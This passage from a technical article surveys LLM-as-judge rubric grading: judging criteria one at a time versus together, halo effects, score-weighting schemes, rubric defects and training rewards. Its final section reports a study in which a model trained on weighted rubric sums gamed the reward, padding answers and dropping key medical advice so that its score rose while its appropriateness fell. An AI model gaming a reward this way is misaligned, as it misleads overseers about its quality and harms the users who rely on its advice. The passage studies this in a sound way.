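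Asking about each criterion separately also keeps the judge from skipping one, which can happen in a long reply that covers the whole rubric. Current models rarely do this. Across about 5,000 criterion verdicts per judge, Luna and Gemini returned every one, while DeepSeek omitted one and gave another twice. However, a failed request loses more verdicts when it covers a whole rubric. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed requests in whole-rubric judging, and nine verdicts to nine failed requests in per-criterion judging.

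When a grader judges criteria one at a time, it mainly loses context. A criterion such as "gives any other useful safety advice" makes little sense to a grader that can't see which advice the other criteria cover. The same lack of context may explain why Gemini marked partial explanations generously on the chemistry exam. Seeing the rest of the rubric might prevent such errors, but the overall effect on this kind of work can't be large, because whole-rubric judging changed the three judges' accuracy on chemistry exam answers by between −0.9 and +2.2 percentage points.

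### Large differences with older models

Huynh and colleagues compared the two modes using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. In one test, the models checked whether 250 chatbot outputs had followed their instructions. Three experts had answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each output and given it an overall score from 1 to 5. In the other test, the models graded student essays on three topics, each with four or five criteria. The table shows the models' agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau. The essay figures are averages over all 13 criteria.

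| Work and grader | All criteria together | Separate requests | Separate, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

On the instruction-following questions, both models lost more than 60% of their agreement with people when they judged all the criteria together. Huynh and colleagues noticed that the models' answers were heavily skewed towards "yes" in this setting. The skew alone can't explain the drop, because tau depends only on how the answers rank, and raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking. The models must also have become worse at telling met criteria from unmet ones, or have leaned so strongly towards "yes" every time that the remaining differences between scores were mostly noise.

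A single overall score agreed with people better still, at 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.470 for Llama. These figures are not on the same scale as the earlier ones, so they don't show that splitting a rubric into criteria does harm. The models' scores are probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie, but people's scores often tie, so tau cannot reach 1. Its maximum is the square root of the share of pairs in which people gave the two items different scores. For yes-or-no answers that are half "yes", that share is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.71. For five equally common scores, they are 0.8 and 0.89. If the paper calculated the earlier figures from individual yes-or-no answers, as its description suggests, 0.464 could be as good a result as 0.536.

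The essay results were much closer. Llama agreed with people significantly better on 11 of the 13 criteria when it judged them separately, and significantly worse on none. GPT-4o did better on six and worse on four. On two of the three topics, GPT-4o judged the first criterion, content, more accurately when it saw the whole rubric (0.696 against 0.673, and 0.652 against 0.610), but judged the third, language, less accurately (0.595 against 0.627, and 0.510 against 0.524). On the remaining topic the pattern was nearly the reverse, with the first criterion slightly worse and the last one better. The results on the first two topics would fit an explanation in which the other criteria provide useful context and earlier scores distort later ones, but the remaining topic doesn't fit it, and the researchers never changed the order of the criteria.

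Adding three graded essays and some background to the separate requests helped GPT-4o on all 13 criteria. The average gain was 0.05, far more than the gain from separating the criteria. Llama gained nothing on average, and on one topic the additions made it significantly worse on three of the five criteria. In the instruction-following test, the examples barely affected GPT-4o. They came with different yes-or-no questions from the ones it had to answer, so they could not show what separates a yes from a no on those questions.

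### A benchmark that favours separate judging

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence for judging each criterion in a separate request. It compares this method with judging all criteria together, using a sample from its set of 3,486 yes-or-no criterion judgments on chatbot replies. It tests both methods with and without a written rationale before each verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

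| Setup | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together, no rationale | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| All criteria together, with rationale | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion at a time, no rationale | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion at a time, with rationale | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Judging each criterion separately adds 7 to 12 points, and writing a rationale adds 7 to 9. Qwen gained as many points from explaining its verdicts while judging the whole rubric at once as it did from judging each criterion separately without explanation.

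However, the way the researchers selected the test items favours separate judging:

1. Four models, one of them GPT-4.1, judged all the criteria for each reply together. The researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
2. The same models judged each remaining criterion separately. If all four now agreed, the item went into an "easy" set, with their shared verdict as the correct answer.
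3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the rationales for the criteria still in dispute. If they agreed, the item went into a "hard" set with their verdict as the correct answer. The researchers dropped the rest.

On every item in the benchmark, then, at least one of the four models had given a wrong verdict in whole-rubric judging. Selecting items this way can make whole-rubric judging look less accurate than separate judging even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose each of four judges is right 90% of the time in both modes, and all their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of items. On those items, each judge's whole-rubric verdict is right only 71% of the time, while a new verdict from separate judging is still right 90% of the time. The researchers ran their comparison after selecting the items, and real errors are not independent, so the bias should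 be smaller than the 19-point gap in this example. But a judge that tends to repeat its whole-rubric mistakes will still look worse in that mode than it is.

GPT-4.1 had a further advantage on the easy items because its own separate verdicts had helped to define the correct answers. Its score on those items mostly measures whether it gave the same verdicts again. The results for the two sets, all obtained with rationales, fit this explanation.

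| Items and judge | All together | One at a time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 95.7 | 16.0 |
| Easy, Qwen2.5 32B | 77.2 | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Hard, GPT-4.1 | 59.0 | 63.2 | 4.2 |
| Hard, Qwen2.5 32B | 57.6 | 62.8 | 5.2 |

The hard items are a fairer test, since the four models disagreed about them in both modes. The advantage of separate judging shrinks to 4 or 5 points there. The paper's detailed results include exceptions to its claim that the advantage holds for every type of instruction in both sets. On hard items about system prompts, which set a chatbot's general behaviour, both judges were more accurate with the whole rubric, by 4 and 6 points. The judges' accuracy on the hard set is also close to chance, and the set's labels are imperfect. People who checked 160 items from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of the labels.

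The difference would be even smaller in ordinary grading, because most criteria are not in dispute. The benchmark kept 3,486 of about 20,700 criteria, or 17%. If the two modes were equally accurate on the rest, a 10-point gap on the criteria it kept would be a 1.7-point gap across all of them.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues avoids the filter. Three judges scored one model's replies on the CFBench benchmark. When they judged all the criteria together without rationales, their scores for the same replies ranged from 55% to 80%. When they judged each criterion in a separate request with rationales, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Separate judging seems to make judges agree more, though the rationales may account for part of the change. Closer agreement also doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate.

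### Similar accuracy but different verdicts in newer models

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the most controlled comparison. Their three judges graded 1,021 pieces of work from nine datasets with human labels, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric. They kept the wording of the criteria, the order of the options and the default reasoning settings the same. This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each judge on each dataset.

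In 16 of them, the two modes were at parity, meaning that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference:

| Judge and work | Effect of whole-rubric judging on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini, essays by English learners | +6.1 |
| Luna, essays by English learners | +5.9 |
| Gemini, replies from AI assistants | −4.5 |
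| Luna, long answers to questions | −5.3 |

Among 27 comparisons, one or two would probably pass the test for a clear difference by chance. After a standard correction for this, only the two gains on the essays still pass. Even with these gains, exact agreement with people was only about 20% for Luna and 36% for Gemini. Both judges had been much too strict with these essays, and seeing the whole rubric made them somewhat more lenient. Luna's scores rose by an average of 0.23 levels. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 26% on vocabulary and from 13% to 31% on syntax, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Without the essays, each judge's average change was between −0.7 and +1.2 points, within the margin of error.

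The modes still produced many different verdicts. To learn how many would have changed even without switching modes, the researchers repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the work. For that sample only, the last column compares how often verdicts differed between modes with how often they changed on a rerun.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between modes, all work | Verdicts that differed between reruns, sample | Extra changes due to mode, sample (points, 95% interval) |
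|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 (6.1 to 12.7) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 (6.5 to 14.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 (0.7 to 6.4) |

More than half of the verdict changes between modes are therefore ordinary variation. The rest, between 3.5% and 10% of all verdicts, appear to come from the change of mode. Eight days passed between the two sets of runs, so a change in the services could also have contributed.

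These extra changes left average accuracy almost the same because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong, and others moved from one wrong level to another. A stable average may be enough for someone comparing two chatbots over a thousand replies, but the individual changes matter more to a student whose single essay passes in one mode and fails in the other. A developer who switches modes partway through a project should regrade the earlier work, since some differences between old and new scores would otherwise come from the switch.

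### Long work and groups of criteria

The nine datasets contain mostly short texts, such as chat replies, exam answers and essays. Peng and colleagues tested judging several criteria at once on much longer work, running six reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 on a fifth of their benchmark. On the research reports, putting several criteria in one request raised or lowered accuracy slightly. On the coding sessions, which are about seven times as long, every model lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points.

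The evidence for one criterion in a coding session may be spread across dozens of commands, edits and repairs, so a judge searching for several kinds of evidence at once plausibly misses more of it. But the size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. The sample was a fifth of the coding items, or about 170, and if it had the same mix as the full set, only about 29 of those criteria were unmet, roughly seven in each of the four categories. One changed verdict on an unmet criterion would therefore move the overall score by almost 2 points. The scoring software also assigned a random verdict whenever it couldn't read a reply. Longer replies with several verdicts may be unreadable more often, in which case formatting errors would explain part of the loss. All six models lost accuracy, and that is better evidence of a real effect than the size of any single drop.

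A grader can also judge criteria in groups. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) tested an AI agent called Gandalf that grades one group per session. The table reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
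| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Groups of 16 criteria had the highest accuracy, but the differences are small and could reflect chance. More clearly, going from 16 criteria to four nearly tripled the cost without a measurable benefit. The experiment did not include sessions with a single criterion.

### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between these experiments is the age of the models. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 did worse with whole rubrics on short texts, while the three newer judges mostly did not. Newer models may be better at keeping several instructions apart. But Peng and colleagues' models were also recent, and they lost accuracy on coding sessions, so any improvement has limits. A direct test would run old and new judges on the same items in both modes, which none of these studies did.

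Reasoning before the verdict is another possible explanation, because all the newer judges do it by default. Pan and colleagues' results are evidence against this. Asking for a rationale raised accuracy in both modes but barely narrowed the gap between them, from 8.0 to 7.5 points for Qwen and from 12.1 to 11.7 for GPT-4.1. A short rationale may not be comparable to the longer reasoning that newer models learn in training. But Luna wrote only about 50 tokens of reasoning per criterion when it judged whole rubrics, and its average accuracy outside the learner essays did not clearly fall.

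Writing the reasons first doesn't always help either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared the two orders with two small judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, measured against a vote of three stronger models. The paper suggests that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then base its verdict on it.

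Yes-or-no criteria alone do not seem enough to explain the big losses in Huynh and colleagues' experiment, although those losses came on yes-or-no questions and the small ones on graded essays. Two of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine datasets also used yes-or-no criteria, and all six comparisons on those were at parity. One of the two averaged 6.8 criteria per answer, so a short rubric does not explain the parity either.

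The format of the reply may matter more. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges had to label each verdict with the name of its criterion and add an explanation, which separates one verdict from the next. Huynh and colleagues read their scores from the probability of "yes" or "no" at each answer. After several "yes" answers in a row, a language model tends to continue the pattern, which could produce the skew they observed. None of the experiments tested this, but it would be easy to do so by asking one judge for the same verdicts with and without explanations between them.

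How researchers combine the scores explains less. Huynh and colleagues point out that counting the share of "yes" answers weights each question equally, while a person giving an overall score may weight them differently. That could lower the agreement between criterion scores and an overall score, but it cannot explain a difference between separate and joint judging when both use the same formula.

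Judging the whole rubric at once is therefore a reasonable default for short answers and a current judge. For long records of an agent's work, and for older or smaller judges, it is safer to judge each criterion in a separate request, or at least to split the criteria into small groups. Any developer with some human-graded work can test both modes on it. The test should include a rerun of each mode, to separate the effect of the mode from ordinary variation between runs.

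### What the extra requests cost

In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging the whole rubric at once, but the cost rose by much less.

| Judge | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

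Most of the money paid for text that the judges wrote, including their reasoning. A judge has to write something about every criterion whether it scores them one at a time or all together, so this cost grows slowly. DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because its requests went through a marketplace that passed them to different suppliers. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

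Discounts for repeated text also helped. Many AI companies charge less for the opening of a request if they have recently processed the same opening, a practice called *prompt caching*. Without it, Luna's ratio would have been 2.36. The discount covered the general instructions but not the answer being graded, because each request put the criterion before the answer. Putting the answer first would give all the requests about it a much longer shared opening, but a developer would need to check that the new order did not change the verdicts.

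The order matters little for a one-page answer, but input accounts for most of the cost of grading long work. Ten separate requests about a 49,400-token coding session contain about 494,000 tokens of session text, compared with 49,400 for a single request. Unless the session is cached, the separate requests could cost nearly ten times as much. Judging the whole rubric at once therefore saves the most money on long work, but it also carries the most risk there, because separate judging appears to help most on long work.

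### Equal accuracy does not rule out a halo

Judging criteria one at a time and judging them all together can agree equally well with human ratings and still differ in how much the score on one criterion affects the score on another. This is because the halo effect distorts scores most when an answer is strong on some criteria and weak on others, as the paracetamol reply is.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, built a measure around such answers. To apply it to safety, for example, a researcher would take all the answers that people had given the same safety score. Half of these go into an "even" group, in which people's other scores are most similar to the safety score, and half into an "uneven" group. The researcher repeats this for each safety score and pools the groups. Then

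gap = correlation between judge and people on even answers − correlation on uneven answers

A judge that looked only at safety should do about equally well on both groups, while one that followed its general impression would do worse on the uneven answers, which would widen the gap. Because the paper uses the absolute value of this difference, chance alone will usually produce a gap above zero.

Three open-weight models scored summaries, chat replies and stories, both one criterion at a time and on all criteria together. Each time, they wrote an analysis before giving scores. The table averages the results over four datasets.

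| Judge | Agreement with people (tau), separate | Agreement, together | Gap, separate | Gap, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.415 | 0.414 | 0.183 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.407 | 0.409 | 0.164 | 0.205 |

Qwen3's overall agreement with people was the same in both modes, but its gap grew by a quarter when it judged the criteria together. On the chat replies, its agreement rose from 0.491 to 0.520 while the gap widened from 0.101 to 0.172. Someone who looked only at agreement on those replies would have chosen joint judging without noticing that the model's judgments of the criteria had become less independent.

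For the other two models, the mode made little difference. This is a weaker effect than the one Sunkavalli found, where the excess correlation halved, but the two measures are different, and Sunkavalli's models gave no reasons when they scored the whole rubric. Here, stray remarks in the written analyses may have affected the scores in both modes, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. In one example from the paper, Llama was supposed to analyze only whether a summary included the important information, but its analysis also described the text as disjointed.

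Li and Chaturvedi tested this explanation by having each model delete remarks about other criteria from its own analysis and then score the text again. The gaps fell to between 0.139 and 0.164, and agreement barely changed. Telling the models not to let other qualities influence the score had no consistent effect. Off-topic remarks therefore account for a small part of the gap, most of which remained both with separate requests and after the deletions.

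FactScore, an older method with a more specific procedure, did better. It checks whether a summary is faithful to its source article by splitting the summary into small claims and testing each one against the article. Its gap was only 0.05 to 0.06, not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the same three models had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22 when they judged faithfulness in the usual way. The method leaves little room for a general impression because the model never scores the summary as a whole. In the paracetamol case, the equivalent would be to extract the stated daily maximum and compare it with 4 grams.

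## Combining criterion scores into one grade

Even if every criterion score is right, the grade depends on how the scores are combined. The careful reader scored the paracetamol answer 2, 4, 5 and 1. Weighting the criteria equally gives a grade of 3, giving safety half the weight and splitting the rest equally gives 2.3, and taking the lowest score gives 1.

There are three common ways to reach an overall grade. The grader can assign it directly after reading the whole rubric, weighting the criteria implicitly. Software can add up the criterion scores using fixed weights chosen by the rubric's author. Or a researcher can collect overall grades from people and find the weights that best reproduce them.

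### A formula with penalties

The Autorubric framework by Rao and Callison-Burch uses a fixed formula. Each criterion has a verdict value between 0 and 1 and a positive or negative weight:

score = (sum of weight × value over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

The software raises a result below 0 to 0 and lowers one above 1 to 1. Here is a small rubric applied to the 8-gram answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
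|---|---|---|---|
| States a daily maximum of no more than 4 grams | 5 | unmet | 0 |
| Gives the interval between doses | 2 | met | 2 |
| Warns about cold remedies | 2 | met | 2 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1 | met | 1 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | −4 | met | −4 |

The points add up to 1 and the positive weights to 10, so the score is 0.1. Without the penalty, it would be 0.5. With a penalty of −6, the points would add up to −1 and the score would be 0, the same as for an answer with several more faults.

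If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls by the applied penalties' share of the total penalty weight. With penalties of −4 and −1, an answer that triggers only the −4 penalty scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

How the grader treats criteria it cannot assess also affects the grade. Suppose the answer gives its daily maximum in an image that the grader can't open. Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria in most of their experiments, which removes them from both the numerator and the denominator. Here, skipping both dose criteria would leave 5 points out of 5, even though nobody checked the dose. Counting those criteria as zero would give 0.5.

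*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases faults positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and gives points for avoiding them. Its weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for these pitfall criteria. An empty answer avoids misinformation, so on a rubric with one criterion of each kind it could score 0.8 / 2.8 = 0.29. It would score 0 if misinformation had a negative weight instead.

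### Equal weights and unequal influence

A weight sets how many points a criterion can add, but a criterion affects the ranking of answers only if its scores vary. If every answer gets a 5 for clarity, clarity cannot change the ranking, whatever its weight. One way to measure a criterion's influence is its share of the variance in the total S:

share = weight × covariance of the criterion with S / variance of S

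The criteria's shares of the variance in the combined grade add up to 1. Suppose two uncorrelated criteria each have a weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The first contributes 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the variance and the second contributes 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625, so the first accounts for 1 / 1.0625 = 94% of it.

Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation would make these two shares equal. But if nearly all the answers are safe, safety scores should vary little, and rescaling them would magnify small differences that may only be noise.

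Overlapping criteria count one quality twice. Suppose correctness, safety and clarity each have a weight of 1/3 and a variance of 1. If a wrong dose is the only fault that affects correctness or safety, those two scores rise and fall together. If clarity is unrelated to them, the dose contributes (2/3)² = 4/9 to the variance of the total and clarity contributes (1/3)² = 1/9, so the dose accounts for 80% of the variance. A halo effect can produce similar overlap between criteria that the rubric defines separately.

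A criterion's influence also depends on how well the grader judges it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* as the average score the grader gives to answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. In the Autorubric test on chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the accurate replies on factual accuracy and 39% of the inaccurate ones, a gain of 0.58. If this criterion had a weight of 0.25, getting the facts right would add only 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.145 to the average total.

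One remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, using the true labels to calculate the correction. With finer scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share changed by less than a percentage point in either direction.

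Rescaling a criterion's scores also enlarges their errors. Raising the gain from 0.2 to 1 multiplies the grader's random errors on that criterion by five, so restoring the intended influence of a badly judged criterion can make the total score worse. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers. This method ranked answers better than the others they compared.

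### Totals given by the model

Gunjal and colleagues compared totals calculated by a formula with totals given directly by a model, using each as the reward for training a language model with 7 billion parameters. For the first method, GPT-4o mini judged each criterion separately, and its judgments were combined in a weighted sum. For the second, it read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how the trained models scored on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

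| Reward | Author of the rubrics | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Model-given total | o3-mini | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Weighted sum | GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Model-given total | GPT-4o | 0.319 | 0.366 |
| Rating without a rubric | none | 0.249 | 0.341 |

The total given by the model did better than the weighted sum in all four comparisons, though the standard deviation between repeated tests on the science questions was 0.02 to 0.05. On HealthBench, the weighted sum with o3-mini's rubrics was hardly better than using no rubric.

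Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a model balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. However, a model that rates answers from 1 to 10 can also reward qualities outside the rubric, and it can give different ratings to two answers that meet the same criteria. The rubric's importance labels also did not seem to help the model balance the criteria. In a separate test in which a model gave the total grade, the trained model scored about the same without the labels (0.376) as with them (0.372).

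### Weights fitted to human grades

Criterion weights are easy to recover when people used a formula to combine the scores. Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry exam data did not include the weights, so they estimated the weights by regression from the teaching assistants' totals. The estimates were close to whole numbers, and on three of the four questions the regression explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals.

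People don't use such a formula when they rate their satisfaction with a conversation. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these ratings from a model's answers. For each conversation with a technical support chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered nine questions, including one about overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. A small neural network then learned to predict each person's ratings from the model's answers, using 741 sets of ratings by 24 people. The table shows how well different methods predicted satisfaction in 223 new conversations. The error shown is the root mean squared error.

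| Prediction | Error | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The same average rating every time | 0.82 | none |
| The model's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Fitted network | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Fitted network that also sees the person's other eight ratings | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The network halved the error, but its correlation with people's ratings remained low. It predicted the general level of the ratings better than it identified which conversations people preferred. Much of the improvement came from learning how each person used the scale. Without that adjustment, the error rose to 0.60 and the correlation fell to 0.20. The last row suggests that the model's criterion scores were a bigger obstacle than the way the network combined them.

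Hashemi and colleagues also removed one question at a time. Leaving out the question of whether the chatbot cited sources cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, while leaving out redundancy made almost no difference. This does not mean that people cared most about citations, because a network can use the answer to one question as a clue to something else, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged redundancy so poorly that its answers carried little information.

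### Weighting verdicts by what they reveal

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where some questions reveal more about a student than others. Grading criteria differ in the same way. Suppose 90% of good medical answers and 20% of poor ones state a safe maximum dose, while 80% of good answers and 70% of poor ones have a friendly tone. If one answer meets only the dose criterion and another meets only the tone criterion, equal weights give both one point.

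| Answer | Share of good answers with this pattern | Share of poor answers with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Safe maximum, unfriendly | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |
| No safe maximum, friendly | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |

The two patterns have the same point total but give different evidence about quality. The first is three times as common among good answers as among poor ones, while the second is seven times as common among poor answers as among good ones.

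Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the two groups with a continuous quality z:

probability of meeting a criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

The probability that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *difficulty* b is the quality at which half of answers meet the criterion, and the *discrimination* a is how sharply that share rises with quality. For an answer half a point above b, the probability is 84% if a is 2 and 60% if a is 0.5. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the text of the criterion. Software then finds the z that best fits all the verdicts on the answer, assuming that most answers are near average, and uses it as the total.

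Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B with these totals and with ordinary weighted sums, using GPT-5.5 as the grader. Averaged over four datasets, training with the new totals produced answers that met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria. On hard criteria in two of the datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. They trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance. The method can also pick the most informative criteria for the current answers. Judging only half of the criteria, chosen this way, gave results within 0.1 points of a weighted sum over all of them.

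Letting discrimination vary by criterion seems to have contributed little. When the researchers predicted one verdict from the others, accuracy was 79.5 with varying discrimination and 79.4 with the same value for every criterion, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, which is doubtful for a rubric meant to measure several. A criterion unrelated to the rest gets low discrimination even if it is the most important. The calculation also does not use the rubric's stated weights. The 8-gram answer is good in most respects apart from the dose, so this method could give it a high grade despite the error that matters most. The model also treats verdicts as independent once quality is known, so two criteria that cover the same fault still count as separate evidence.

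### Weighting verdicts by certainty

A grader may be sure that an answer has fewer than 200 words but unsure whether its tone is empathetic. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, give uncertain verdicts less weight:

1. The grader judges each criterion six times, with six differently worded prompts that mean the same thing. The majority verdict counts.
2. Software measures how far the average of the six verdicts lies from the majority verdict. If five say "met" and one says "unmet", the distance is 1/6.
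3. It compares this distance with about 2,000 earlier verdicts for which the right answer is known. There, the distance runs from the average verdict to the right answer.
4. The weight is the share of those earlier distances that are at least as large, with a small correction for sample size.

The last two steps are a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to judge how surprising a new result is. Suppose 99 of 999 earlier verdicts have a distance of at least 1/6. The five-to-one verdict then gets a weight of (1 + 99) / (999 + 1) = 0.1. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0, and every earlier distance is at least that large, so it gets a weight of 1. Software then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a grader is usually unanimous and right, a single dissent can remove most of a criterion's influence.

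Using uncertainty to weight the criteria reportedly led to more accurate choices between pairs of answers than equal weights did. Other ways of using uncertainty had mixed results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, weighting each verdict by how often it recurred in repeated random runs raised accuracy from 0.625 to 0.731 on one benchmark but lowered it from 0.729 to 0.711 on another.

One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the approach. A warm answer to an anxious job applicant meets three of five criteria, and a curt one meets four because the grader wrongly credits it with an empathetic tone. Ignoring that criterion leaves both answers with three out of four. Reducing its weight can therefore bring the two close to a tie, but it cannot put the warm answer ahead unless the verdict on tone changes. If the grader makes the same mistake under all six wordings, the wrong verdict gets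 full weight.

### Missing, merged and redundant criteria

No formula for combining scores can correct for a quality that the rubric leaves out. If two criteria measure the same quality, that quality counts twice. When one criterion merges two requirements, such as "states a safe maximum and says when to see a doctor", an answer that fails one part gets the same result as an answer that fails both.

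In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such defects can be detected before anyone uses the rubric. They took 60 expert-written rubrics and made 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight defects. For every version they calculated 17 measures, including the number of criteria, how similar the criteria are, and how many of five simulated experts considered each criterion essential.

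| Defect | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|
| Missing criteria | The number of criteria changed, but the share rated essential held steady |
| Merged criteria | Fewer criteria, and the remaining ones looked more relevant |
| Redundant criteria | The similarity measure rose, as it did for no other defect |

A merged criterion looks more relevant because it covers more of the task. Optimising a rubric for average relevance could therefore produce fewer, vaguer criteria. Missing criteria are the hardest of the three to notice, because someone reading a rubric with eight criteria may not realise that it should have twelve.

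A simple classifier identified the planted defect from the 17 measures in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics. The comparison favours the classifier, because it used the change in each measure from the undamaged rubric. Claude saw only the task and one version of the rubric, and it also had to consider that the rubric might be sound. It correctly identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics. Like Claude, a developer with a new rubric has no undamaged original for comparison.

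Aich and colleagues also examined the weights in the original rubrics. In 10 of the 48 they could score, higher-weighted criteria tended to be the ones that the simulated experts considered less essential. GPT-5.5 simulated these experts, so the result shows a disagreement between a model and the people who wrote the rubrics, and those people may have been right. On average, an answer could also fail the lowest-weighted of the essential criteria and still keep 95% of the total score, a finding that depends less on exact priorities.

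### The total as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore learns to do whatever raises the total score most easily.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with Qwen3 4B on medical questions. The table shows two scores that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the trained models. The coverage score uses the kind of detailed criteria that training rewarded. The appropriateness score uses physician-written criteria that training did not include, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

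| Reward used in training | Coverage score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One total given by the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When trained on a weighted sum of criterion scores, the model earned more points, but its appropriateness fell by more than half and its answers became four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two graders that compared answers without a rubric chose the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs.

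Before training, the researchers could see that a model could raise its score by dropping the key advice and naming one more item. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Mentioning a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the sum by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

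Grouping criteria reduces this kind of compensation because an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in it. On the small paracetamol rubric without its penalty, the 8-gram answer scores 0.5 as a weighted sum. If the daily maximum and the interval form one group (weight 7) and the other two criteria form another (weight 3), the answer fails the first group and scores 0.3.

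None of the rewards in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Even with the rewritten groups, answers were about three times as long as before training. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

Other results suggest that reducing compensation does not always help. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that puts most of the weight on an answer's lowest criterion score. All three models scored lower when trained with this reward than with equal weights, by 3 to 4 points on average over six benchmarks and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on HealthBench, the only medical one.

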